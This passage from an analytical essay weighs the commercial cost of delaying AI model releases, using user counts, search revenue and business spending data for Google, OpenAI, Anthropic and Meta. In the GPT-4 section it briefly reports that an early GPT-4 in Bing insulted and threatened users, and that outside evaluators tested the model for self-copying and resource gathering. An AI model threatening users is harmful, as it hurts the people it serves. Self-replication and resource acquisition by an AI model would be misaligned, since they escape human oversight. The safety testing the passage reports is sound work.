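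Not all of the $2.7 billion was a cost of waiting, because the licence and the 30 researchers were worth something to Google whatever had happened in 2021. But the figure also leaves out what Google lost by doing without Shazeer and De Freitas for almost three years, including the whole scramble after ChatGPT. The price also reflects the market of 2024, when ChatGPT's success had made such researchers far more expensive. In 2021 Google might have kept both men by promising them a public demonstration of their chatbot. Still, $2.7 billion was less than 1 percent of Alphabet's 2022 revenue of nearly $283 billion, while a small lab that lost its best researchers this way could not have bought them back.

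### ChatGPT's users and Gemini's

The larger possible loss from waiting is the market for consumer chatbots. OpenAI publishes weekly users of ChatGPT, while Google publishes monthly users of the Gemini app. The table pairs the figures for the closest available dates. The ChatGPT numbers come from ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The Gemini numbers come from SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), except the first, from Dutchcowboys' *Gemini heeft meer dan 1 miljard gebruikers*, and the last, from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

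| | ChatGPT, weekly users | Gemini app, monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 500m (end of March) | 400m (May) |
| October 2025 | 800m | 650m |
| February 2026 | over 900m | 750m |
| August 2026 | over 1bn | 1bn |
| October 2026 | 1.2bn | 1bn |

Gemini grew from 400 million users to a billion in about fifteen months, but ChatGPT grew almost as fast. Gemini's user count was about 80 percent of ChatGPT's in spring 2025 and about 83 percent in October 2026, if the billion that Pichai repeated that month was still current. The two had been briefly level in August, before ChatGPT added about 200 million weekly users in two months. In December OpenAI again put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion.

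The gap is wider than the table suggests. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but appears in only one of four weekly counts. If 60 percent of Gemini's monthly users opened it in a typical week, it would have 600 million weekly users, half as many as ChatGPT. The 60 percent is an assumption, since Google does not publish a weekly figure and has not said how it defines an active user.

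SiliconANGLE also concluded that a meaningful share of Gemini's billion users got it by default rather than by choosing to download it. Google builds Gemini into Android phones, the Chrome browser and its office software, and it scheduled Gemini to replace Google Assistant on Android in September 2026. De Freitas and Shazeer had asked Google to put a chatbot into Assistant in 2020. Six years later, Google has done something close to that with a much better model.

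Web traffic is another useful measure, because people who type in a site's address have usually chosen the product. According to Similarweb figures reported by Dutchcowboys, ChatGPT had 55.7 percent of worldwide web traffic to AI chatbots and similar tools in October 2026. Gemini had 24.2 percent, up from 13.6 percent a year earlier. Gemini is gaining quickly on this measure, which leaves out people who talk to it through their phones. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) put ChatGPT's share even lower in June, but the two figures probably rest on different counts, so they do not show that ChatGPT recovered over the summer.

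Google's growth may have slowed ChatGPT somewhat. According to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, OpenAI had meant to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It got there about eight months late, though the target may have been too ambitious.

ChatGPT's lead is clearer among paying customers. OpenAI said in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million of them, counting individual subscribers and business seats. Google does not say how many people pay for its AI plans. If the number were impressive, Google would probably have included it when announcing the billionth user.

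### Search revenue since 2022

Google's managers had feared that chatbots, their own or a rival's, would damage search. The table gives Google's third-quarter revenue from search and related advertising for each year, according to Alphabet's quarterly reports. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) has the last two figures.

| Third quarter | Search revenue | Growth over the year before |
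|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $39.5bn | |
| 2023 | $44.0bn | 11% |
| 2024 | $49.4bn | 12% |
| 2025 | $56.6bn | 15% |
| 2026 | $63.4bn | 12% |

Search revenue has grown by 60 percent since the last full quarter before ChatGPT. Growth was faster in early 2026. Pichai reported 19 percent for the first quarter (*Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026) and 17 percent for the second (*Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). Search might have grown more without ChatGPT, but growth does not usually speed up in a business that is losing customers to a rival.

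In the third quarter of 2026, search revenue came in below the $64.96 billion that analysts expected. Alphabet's shares fell about 8 percent after hours, though Infobae's *Gemini superó los 1.000 millones de usuarios* (2026) attributed the fall mainly to heavy spending on data centres. Pichai said the same week that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. If searches grew faster while revenue growth slowed, Google was probably earning less per search than it would have on the earlier trend. This could be because AI answers give people less reason to click on advertisements, the problem TheWrap described in 2022, or because the quarter was weak for advertising. One quarter's results are not enough to tell which.

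OpenAI says ChatGPT now handles about one search-like question for every five that Google handles. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI did not say which Google figure it used, or which period and countries it covered. In mid-2025, the marketing software company Ahrefs estimated the ratio at about 12 percent. Even if the higher figure is right, many of those questions must be additional ones, because Google searches have also increased.

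### Whether Google recovered

Google caught up in model quality in about three years. It released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and Pichai called it a "major milestone" in *Q4 earnings call*. OpenAI's managers were alarmed enough to declare their own code red, three years after Google's, and hurried out GPT-5.2. Google has not kept a steady lead since, and Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing in July 2026. But on October 28, 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon. Infobae reported that it had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined measure of models' abilities, ahead of the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Only a small group of security specialists could use it at first.

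Google also gained business customers. Revenue at Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells access to Gemini, doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and reached $30.7 billion. Some of that money comes from other AI companies that rent Google's chips, so the revenue reflects demand for AI in general as much as demand for Gemini.

Google has only partly recovered in the consumer market after four years. *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer in May, claimed that Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT in relevance and usefulness. The numbers support a more modest claim. Google went from having no public chatbot to being a strong second, and its share of web traffic is rising, but ChatGPT still has more than twice Gemini's traffic and has kept adding users very quickly. Google has had better models and default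 placement for a year, so if those alone could win back the lead, it should have managed more by now. Its loss of first place seems more likely than not to last, but traffic is shifting too quickly to call the loss permanent.

Google and Anthropic released their chatbots in the same month, so the length of the delay cannot explain why Claude's consumer audience remained tiny while Gemini had hundreds of millions of users by the end of 2025. Google could put its chatbot on phones that people already owned and pay for years of free use out of its advertising profits, and Anthropic could do neither. Anthropic also cared less about consumers, which accounts for some of the gap. A late release seems to do much less lasting damage to a company that already has a way to reach its customers.

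It is still unclear what Google would have gained from an earlier release. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, has described LaMDA as ChatGPT before ChatGPT and claimed that Google could have changed the course of the AI boom by launching it, according to Kelly. The roughly $1 trillion that OpenAI sought for its IPO is an upper limit on Google's loss, because OpenAI would still have existed and competed, it earns a good deal from products other than its chatbot, and Google has already won part of the consumer market.

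The history of Character.AI is a reason to put the figure much lower. In 2022 its founders, De Freitas and Shazeer, released a public chatbot using similar technology, as they had wanted Google to do. Investors valued the company at $1 billion, but by 2024 it was struggling. Google would have brought hundreds of millions of Assistant users to the same technology, which might have been enough for it to succeed. But Google was also worried about errors and advertising, so it might well have released a cautious, limited LaMDA in 2021 that few people would have kept using.

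## Four delays that drew less attention

When OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in November 2022, it was holding back a much stronger model, GPT-4, which had finished training in August. It released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, the same day Anthropic released Claude. People rarely count this among the expensive delays, and three later ones also drew little attention. Anthropic promised Claude Opus 3.5 for 2024 and never released it. In February 2025, Anthropic held Claude 3.7 Sonnet for about a week to test whether the model could help someone make a bioweapon. Meta postponed Llama 4 Behemoth that spring because its engineers could not make the model good enough.

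Safety was a reason for only the GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet delays. But most customers don't care why a model is late, so delays caused by weak performance are also evidence of what a lab loses commercially by waiting.

### GPT-4's seven months of testing

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives the fullest account of the wait, describing the model's risks and how the company tested for them. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields including chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk, to look for dangerous behaviour. An early version could help with planning attacks and finding sellers of illegal goods, so OpenAI trained later versions to refuse such requests. In preliminary tests, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources without help.

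OpenAI wrote that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launching GPT-4, partly because it feared a race in which safety standards would fall. Amodei gives nearly the same reason for withholding Claude in 2022. OpenAI also asked forecasters with good track records how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect the pace of the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow it. OpenAI did not wait that long, so it was willing to accept a six-month delay but not a twelve-month one.

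Much of the seven months was probably ordinary product work. OpenAI seems to have meant pretraining when it said "finished training". A pretrained model still needs fine-tuning, which is further training on examples and human ratings that teaches it to follow instructions. OpenAI also used data from ChatGPT to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts, and ChatGPT had no public users until the end of November, so the released version could not have existed before December. OpenAI wrote at the launch that six months of work had produced its best results yet on factual accuracy, following instructions and refusing forbidden requests. Employees told Fortune (2023) that the work was meant to make the model easier to use as well as safer. Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into Bing in February 2023, and it insulted and threatened some users, so the model was probably not ready much earlier than March.

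GPT-4 may not have been late. Before OpenAI hurried out ChatGPT, it had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out.

OpenAI was well ahead at the time. Neither Google nor Anthropic had a chatbot on sale, so people who might have paid for GPT-4 used ChatGPT, which ran on an older model. OpenAI began selling ChatGPT subscriptions in February 2023, a month after Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment. OpenAI had half of business usage in 2023 and $3.7 billion in revenue in 2024. It probably missed some subscription revenue that winter, but its customers had no rival to switch to, and few labs have been in that position since.

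### The Opus model that never came out

Opus was for a long time the largest and most expensive of Anthropic's models. In June 2024 Anthropic said it would release Opus 3.5 later that year. By November, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, Amodei would say only that it would arrive "at some point". The next Opus model, Claude Opus 4, launched on May 22, 2025 (Fortune, 2025). If Opus 4 counts as the replacement, it came nearly five months after the original end-of-2024 deadline.

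Amodei gave no specific reason. He described months of pretraining on tens of thousands of chips and said a model's intelligence and personality can change unpredictably between versions. The Decoder noted that OpenAI and Google were reportedly getting disappointing results from their own new models at the time. The most likely explanation seems to be that the model performed poorly for its cost, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

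Anthropic's revenue still grew almost twelvefold in 2025. The first-half figures are more useful here, because Opus 4 was on sale for less than six weeks of that period. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* puts first-half revenue at $1.16 billion, three times the total for all of 2024.

Anthropic's run rate grew at about the same pace before and after Opus 4 came out. It doubled in the four months to April 2025, from $1 billion to $2 billion. It then tripled in about seven months, which is the same as doubling every four and a half, from $3 billion in May (according to Big Technology, a newsletter) to $9 billion at the end of the year (according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). Growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, so Opus 4 may have helped keep it up, but there is no sign in these figures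 that the missing Opus held Anthropic back much.

One reason is that Anthropic's smaller models had already overtaken the old Opus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, outperformed it at a fifth of the price, and Amodei said that Haiku 3.5 matched it. Another reason is that OpenAI, which was well ahead of Anthropic, was late too. It had expected to release GPT-5 around the middle of 2024, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model*, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025. When several labs struggle with the same technical problem, none of them loses much ground by being late, but a lab that holds back a model for safety may be the only one waiting.

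### A week of bioweapons tests

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was days from release in mid-February 2025 when senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that it might help someone make a bioweapon. Amodei was then closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in May. The employees who test for such dangers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. They worked from a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts and offered to finish the tests in 72 hours by going without sleep. Amodei told them they would do a bad job that way and should take longer. After almost a week they concluded the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it on February 24.

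Anthropic's safety policy at the time assigned each model a level. A level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but nothing reliable or more detailed than a search engine could find, and Anthropic could release it as usual. A level 3 model could significantly help a person with basic technical knowledge to make or use such a weapon. Before releasing one, Anthropic had to strengthen its protections against theft and misuse. Until then it had to weaken the model, block some of its answers or keep it off the market.

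A bad result could therefore have turned a delay of days into one of months. Anthropic was already working on the level 3 protections and first used them for Opus 4 in May, so the protections were perhaps three months from ready in February. Amodei accepted that risk when he ordered more careful tests.

He called the delay "painful", given the competition. OpenAI had several times Anthropic's revenue, xAI had released Grok 3 a week earlier, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 three days later. But the delay cost little money. Anthropic's annualized revenue in March was $1.4 billion, or about $27 million a week. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had immediately raised revenue by 30 percent, a week's wait would have cost $8 million, about 0.01 percent of the company's value. Even 30 percent may be too high, because *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, a review published at the release, notes that Anthropic kept the previous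 Sonnet's price, so any extra revenue had to come from extra use. The tests also began before the planned release date, so the release probably slipped by less than a week.

The investors went ahead with the round, which closed in March, though they may not have known about the warning. By February 2026 the run rate was $14 billion, up tenfold in eleven months, and the effect of a week's delay would not be visible in growth that fast.

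Amodei and his colleagues are the main sources for this story, and it makes them look careful. A reputation for care may have helped sales. According to Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, it was helping the company win over big businesses. Peter Zaffino, the chief executive of the insurer AIG, told Bloomberg Businessweek that he chose Anthropic for its focus on trustworthiness and citing sources accurately. But accurate citations have little to do with bioweapons, and AIG signed its contract before the hold, so it is hard to credit the week of tests with winning customers.

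### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta planned to release Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, at its first AI developer conference in April 2025. The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms* reported that Meta postponed the release to June and then to the autumn or later. Meta never released the model. According to Quartz, its engineers had struggled to improve on earlier Llama models, and employees disagreed about whether the gain was large enough to justify a release. The other Llama 4 models had also been late. MT Newswires' *Meta Platforms Plans to Debut Llama 4 AI Model in April* (2025) relayed a report that the models had done worse than expected on technical tests and that Meta worried about lagging behind OpenAI.

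Meta's shares fell more than 2 percent on the day news of Behemoth's delay came out, a loss of over $30 billion for a company worth roughly $1.6 trillion. However, Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and it let anyone download the Llama models for free. In *Meta Delays ‘Behemoth’ AI Model; Business Impact May Be Muted*, PYMNTS expected little effect on business users, who already had the smaller Llama 4 models. Meta's revenue rose 22 percent in 2025, to about $201 billion. Meta also got some use out of Behemoth without releasing it, because it had built the model partly to teach smaller ones, as Crouse (2025) explained in *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*.

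Catching up was the expensive part. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. That is about five times what Google paid in the deal that brought back Shazeer. But Meta would have needed to catch up even if it had released Behemoth on time, so the $14 billion is better seen as a cost of having a weak model than of delaying it.

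Wang's team released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, a year after Behemoth's original release date. By July, an updated version was competitive with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on some tests at a fraction of the price, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*. A company with Meta's money can apparently fall a year behind schedule and still get close to the leading labs.

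### Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google had a similar failure in 2026, while its competitors kept releasing better models. In May Pichai said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June. Google changed the training data in late June to improve the model's programming, but the results were disappointing, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 3 percent after Bloomberg reported the delay in July, according to Outlook Business. At the end of September Google dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro and announced a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, for selected cybersecurity partners. It opened Argon to everyone on October 13 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

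Google kept selling smaller models in the meantime. By early September it had released four Flash models in 106 days and claimed that the newest matched competitors' larger models on some tests (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). Google's advertising and cloud revenue also kept growing during the delay.

Google's loss is easier to see in its staff and reputation. Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* reported that Demis Hassabis stepped aside as head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, and that several leaders of the Gemini project left. It also reported that Google had begun to advertise its models more for their low price than as the most capable. Half a dozen current and former employees told Axios (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026) that poor morale was making the models late, so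 the delay did not necessarily cause the departures.

### How long performance delays last

Each performance delay in the table runs from the model's expected release date to the release of a model that could replace it. Of the four delayed models, only GPT-5 eventually came out under its own name.

| Late model | Expected | Replacement or eventual release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | mid-2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | about 13 months |
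| Claude Opus 3.5 | by end of 2024 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | almost 5 months |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 12 months |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | June 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | 3.5 months |

These delays average a little over eight months. The sample leaves out models that arrived on time and small delays that the press missed, so it can't show how often a typical model is late. Delays are common for the most expensive models, though. Bloomberg Businessweek observed in May 2025 that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all fallen behind schedule on such models.

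This gives a rough base rate for judging a safety hold. Anthropic held Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a much shorter time, and its 2026 hold on Mythos lasted about four months, half the average. Managers who say their company can't wait a few weeks for safety tests need to explain why it could wait months for better programming scores.

### Whether a weak model had revenue to lose

A lab loses little by withholding a model that few people would have paid for, but a safety hold may keep its best product off the market. Labs are more likely to find dangerous abilities in their strongest models, so a model held for safety will tend to be one that would have sold well.

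This objection is right about the decision to delay. A lab that earns $100 million a week might expect a new model to raise that to $130 million. If the model is as good as planned, holding it for ten weeks costs $300 million. If it is weak and would add only $5 million a week, the same delay costs $50 million. Using the weak model to estimate the cost of holding the strong one would therefore give one-sixth of the actual figure.

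But the lab with the weak model is also $300 million short of its plan after ten weeks. Of that shortfall, $50 million comes from holding the model and $250 million from failing to build a strong one. Its customers, like those of a lab that is withholding a strong model, can keep using the older models or go to a competitor. Performance delays are therefore also a test of whether customers who go without a new model for months will leave for good.

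These delays also avoid one weakness of the evidence from safety holds. A lab can choose to delay for safety when it has a comfortable lead, but it can't choose when a training run disappoints. Google's disappointing run came while OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing stronger models, and Google's revenue still grew. But Google makes most of its money from advertising, so it is a poor stand-in for a smaller lab. Anthropic in early 2025 is a closer comparison because it depended on selling its models, and its revenue run rate doubled in four months without a new Opus.

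A safety hold should be easier to bear in some ways. A lab with a finished model can use it for its own research, train smaller models with it or offer it to selected customers, and can release it soon after solving the problem, whereas Google had to abandon Gemini 3.5 Pro and replace it. The news about Behemoth and Gemini 3.5 Pro also told investors that the companies were struggling to build good models, so the 2 to 3 percent falls in share price probably overstate the effect of a delay alone.

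The comparison is least reassuring when the lab has no good substitute on sale. Anthropic could do without Opus 3.5 because customers had Sonnet, and Google had its Flash models. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the model Anthropic's programming customers were waiting for. A safety hold can also remove the substitutes if smaller models built from the dangerous one have the same abilities.

If the tests in February 2025 had gone badly, Anthropic might have held the model until its level 3 protections were ready in May. Its run rate grew from $1.4 billion to $3 billion that spring, which brought in roughly $200 million more over three months than a flat run rate would have. If half of that came from the new model, the delay would have cost about $100 million, or less than 0.2 percent of investors' valuation of Anthropic. The greater danger would have been that programmers would spend those three months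 using a competitor's model and stay with it.

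## How fast business customers moved between OpenAI and Anthropic

Business spending records give some idea of how readily customers who try a competitor's model during a delay stay with it or come back. Between 2023 and late 2026, many companies adopted Anthropic alongside or instead of OpenAI, and some later moved part of their spending back. Anthropic took almost three years to overtake OpenAI among one payments company's customers, but later shifts were much faster. On a platform for developers, OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined sales rose from a quarter to about half in roughly eight months, and Google made a similar gain against Anthropic in one month.

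### Where the figures come from

Most of the figures come from Ramp, which issues corporate cards and pays invoices for businesses. Its economists publish two measures that people often confuse. Adoption is the percentage of Ramp's customers that pay an AI company anything, so, as The Decoder pointed out, a firm that spends $20 a month counts as much as one that spends $2 million. Share of spending counts dollars instead of payers.

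Ramp's data covers between 70,000 and 85,000 businesses, most of them American. It leans towards fast-growing technology companies and omits individual developers, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*, a Wall Street Journal report from autumn 2026. It probably also misses much of the spending on Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because those customers pay the cloud company instead of Anthropic. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes the adoption series, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports from it that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September, which is too broad a description of Ramp's customers.

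OpenRouter, owned by the payments company Stripe, lets developers send requests to hundreds of AI models through one connection. Its comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic covers about 120,000 companies, mostly AI startups. They can switch models very easily, so they probably react faster to a new release than most businesses do. The platform was also small when Fradkin (2025) studied it in *Demand for LLMs*. In April 2025 its users spent a little over $200,000 a day on all models, about 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the time. Fradkin also noted that the traffic leaned towards programming and role-playing with fictional characters.

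Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a similar gateway for the developers who build on it. Venture firms survey companies about their AI budgets instead. Menlo Ventures estimated that 55 percent of what large companies spend on sending requests directly to models went to Anthropic and 9 percent to Google, according to Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026). Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has a stake in the result.

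### Anthropic's rise

In mid-2023, a few months after Claude went on sale, fewer than 1 percent of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI had half of business usage that year. Anthropic's largest monthly gain up to late 2025 came in March 2025, when its adoption rose 3.6 points to 7 percent, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic's adoption passed OpenAI's in April 2026.

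| Share of Ramp's customers that pay | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, as first published | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| January 2026, as first published | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April 2026, as first published | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| October 2025, in later data | 16.6% | 40.6% |
| September 2026 | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Ramp's later data has higher values for the same month, so the first three rows can't be compared directly with the last three. OpenAI's later value for October 2025 is 4.8 points higher than the original. If the gap was the same in April 2026, OpenAI gained about 3.5 points between April and September 2026, rather than the 8.3 points a direct comparison gives.

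Companies mostly added Anthropic to the AI services they already had. *Anthropic's breakout month*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reported that 16 percent of Ramp's customers paid both labs in January 2026, twice the share of a year earlier. Since 19.5 percent paid Anthropic, about four in five of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI. By May, 52 percent of firms that used either lab used both, according to Ramp (2026), which counted 43 percent of Anthropic's customers as having switched from another AI company. Some of these firms must have kept their old supplier, because Ramp's numbers imply that about two thirds of Anthropic's customers still paid OpenAI. A firm with accounts at both labs can move its spending without signing anything, so switching takes almost no money or effort.

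Anthropic overtook OpenAI in spending earlier than in adoption, probably around the turn of the year. Ramp found OpenAI ahead in mid-September 2026 for the first time since December. The heaviest spenders seem to have moved first. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. That is about 850 firms in a sample of 85,000. If a few hundred of them change their default model, the share of spending shifts but adoption barely changes.

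Ramp Economics Lab's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption* credits Anthropic's rise to Claude Code and to Cowork, a similar tool for office work. It also mentions public sympathy for Anthropic after the US Department of Defense labelled the company a supply chain risk for blocking the use of its models for surveillance and drones.

### OpenAI's recovery

Anthropic received three quarters of what OpenRouter's users spent on the two labs at the beginning of 2026, and about half by September. Its sales there could still have grown, by about a third if joint spending on the two labs doubled in those months.

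OpenRouter's users also differed from the market as a whole. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July, while OpenAI's rose from about $20 billion to more than $40 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Anthropic's share of their combined run rate therefore roughly doubled, from 31 to about 62 percent, while it was probably losing share on OpenRouter. Differences in accounting and OpenAI's many consumers make the comparison imprecise, but not enough to turn a gain that large into a loss.

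Ramp's spending data also showed a brief sign of recovery for OpenAI. Kharazian saw OpenAI ahead in mid-September, shortly after it launched GPT-6 Astra, but by the end of the week Anthropic was back in front by a slim margin. On OpenRouter, OpenAI led for a full week that month, its first weekly lead there in more than two and a half years.

Anthropic's customers spent less in September but did not leave. Their spending on tokens through Ramp fell 13 percent that month, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), while the share of firms paying Anthropic rose by a quarter of a percentage point. Anthropic's 20 percent cut in Opus prices, which probably came with the Claude 5.5 models it began releasing late in the month, explains part of the fall. If the lower price applied for the last ten days and usage stayed the same, the cut reduced spending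 by at most 7 percent. The rest must come from customers who used less, chose cheaper Claude models or sent work elsewhere.

The setback that month hurt Anthropic more than an equal one in spring would have. Token spending through Ramp jumped 42 percent in July but grew only 1.5 percent over August and September together. A lab that loses share in a flat market loses revenue, while in a fast-growing market it can still earn more.

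In October, spending on OpenAI's models grew 2.1 percent and spending on Anthropic's grew 0.5 percent, so OpenAI was still slowly catching up in spending. Anthropic gained 1.1 points of adoption, while OpenAI gained none. In November the largest change involved Google, which released Gemini 4 Neon, a programming model, on the 18th. On Sunday, November 29, Google received 51.5 percent of what OpenRouter's users spent on Google and Anthropic together, according to CFi.CN's *Gemini模型表现突出 谷歌AI支出反超Anthropic* (2026). A month earlier it had received about a quarter.

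One Sunday's data is weak evidence of a new leader. Ramp's economists found that only 6.3 percent of a week's business token use falls on Sunday, compared with the 14.3 percent expected if use were spread evenly across the week. Hobbyists and automated jobs probably account for a larger share of use on Sundays, so Google's share among businesses may have been lower on a Tuesday.

### How much release timing explains

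The table sets the main releases against what happened to shares around the same time.

| Event | Change in share |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Anthropic's adoption on Ramp rose 3.6 points in March, to 7% |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June 2026 | Its adoption rose from 19.5% in January to 34.4% in April |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Anthropic's part of joint spending with OpenAI on OpenRouter was down to about half by September |
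| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI led spending on Ramp for less than a week and on OpenRouter for at least a week |
| Claude 5.5 models, from late September 2026 | Anthropic's token spending on Ramp grew more slowly than OpenAI's in October |
| Gemini 4 Neon, November 2026 | Google doubled its part of joint spending with Anthropic on OpenRouter within a month |

The releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Astra and Neon each coincided with a gain for the lab that made the model. The gain at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release came even though Anthropic had held the model back for about a week.

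The other rows fit less well. Anthropic gained adoption fastest while keeping its strongest model, Mythos, from most customers. It was still improving and selling other models, and might have gained more with Mythos on sale, but a lab does not need to sell its best model to win customers. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable model on general sale when it came out in early June, but its release did not stop OpenAI from catching up.

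The gains were more closely tied to better or cheaper help with programming than to general ability. Engineering teams account for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. OpenRouter's head of insights attributed Google's gain mainly to Neon's performance on complex programming tasks and only partly to price, though Neon costs 25 percent less than Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic gained in the same way from Claude Code.

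New models can also bring in customers who were not paying any AI provider. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* attributed a pause in adoption in November 2025 to the fading effect of that year's advances in AI capabilities. A late release probably only postpones these sales.

Fradkin's study comes closest to testing how a release affects competitors. He tracked daily use of models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025, before and after three launches. Use of each new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped, while use of comparable models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek showed no obvious change. Most buyers of the new Claude had been using the old one. If Anthropic had delayed the release, many of them would presumably have kept paying the same price for Claude 3.5.

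The launch of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 tested whether Claude's customers would leave for a rival. Gemini scored 72.9 percent on a programming test on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its reasoning mode, scored 60.4 percent, and Google charged $1.25 per million input tokens, while Anthropic charged $3. Fradkin saw no clear drop in Claude use. But at first OpenRouter offered only a free version of Gemini with tight usage limits, so customers could not move all their work to it. Traffic on OpenRouter also grew about fivefold in those three months, so Claude could have lost share without its use falling. Fradkin also warned that a large app joining OpenRouter in the same weeks could distort the results.

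### Other reasons for switching

Businesses gave several reasons for switching that had little to do with who released first, and price came up most often. Shortly after launching its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI cut the price of the cheapest, Luna, by 80 percent and of the middle one, Terra, by 20 percent. David Hsu, the chief executive of the software company Retool, said the GPT-5.6 launch was "the main catalyst" for his company's move to mostly OpenAI models. He estimated that he was spending about 20 percent less than he would with Anthropic. An earlier release from Anthropic would have prevented that move only if the new model had been cheaper.

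Anthropic also had so much demand for Claude Code in spring 2026 that the service had frequent outages. Mythos would have needed the same scarce computing power, so the shortage probably reduced what Anthropic lost by holding it back.

Some customers objected to the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic announced that it would keep users' data for 30 days for trust and safety purposes, but Retool's contracts promised its clients that it would delete everything. "So we just never used it," Hsu said. Anthropic later gave some customers control of the stored data. A lab can therefore lose sales by releasing a risky model on time with heavy safeguards, as well as by delaying it.

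Other companies wanted to depend less on one supplier. David Zhu, who runs the sales software startup Reevo, cited this and cost as reasons for moving work from Anthropic to OpenAI, and said his preference could change again. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, is trying to use fewer of Anthropic's models as it builds its own, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. Contracts do little to prevent these shifts. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* cites businesses that have signed or seen such contracts, who say the deals rarely commit a customer to unusually high spending and often include discounts.

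### Open models

OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with open models, which anyone can download and run. According to TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed*, open models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 13 percent in April 2026 to 56 percent in the company's September index, but they accounted for only 14 percent of spending. A token from a closed model therefore cost nearly eight times as much, on average, as one from an open model. Yeni Şafak reported that Anthropic still took almost two thirds of all spending on the gateway in August.

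Chinese models, led by DeepSeek's, carried about two thirds of OpenRouter's tokens in late November, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. Among Ramp's customers, the most expensive OpenAI and Anthropic models (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) took 69.5 percent of spending in October, slightly more than in September. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that Chinese models had not visibly hurt the two labs' adoption by the summer.

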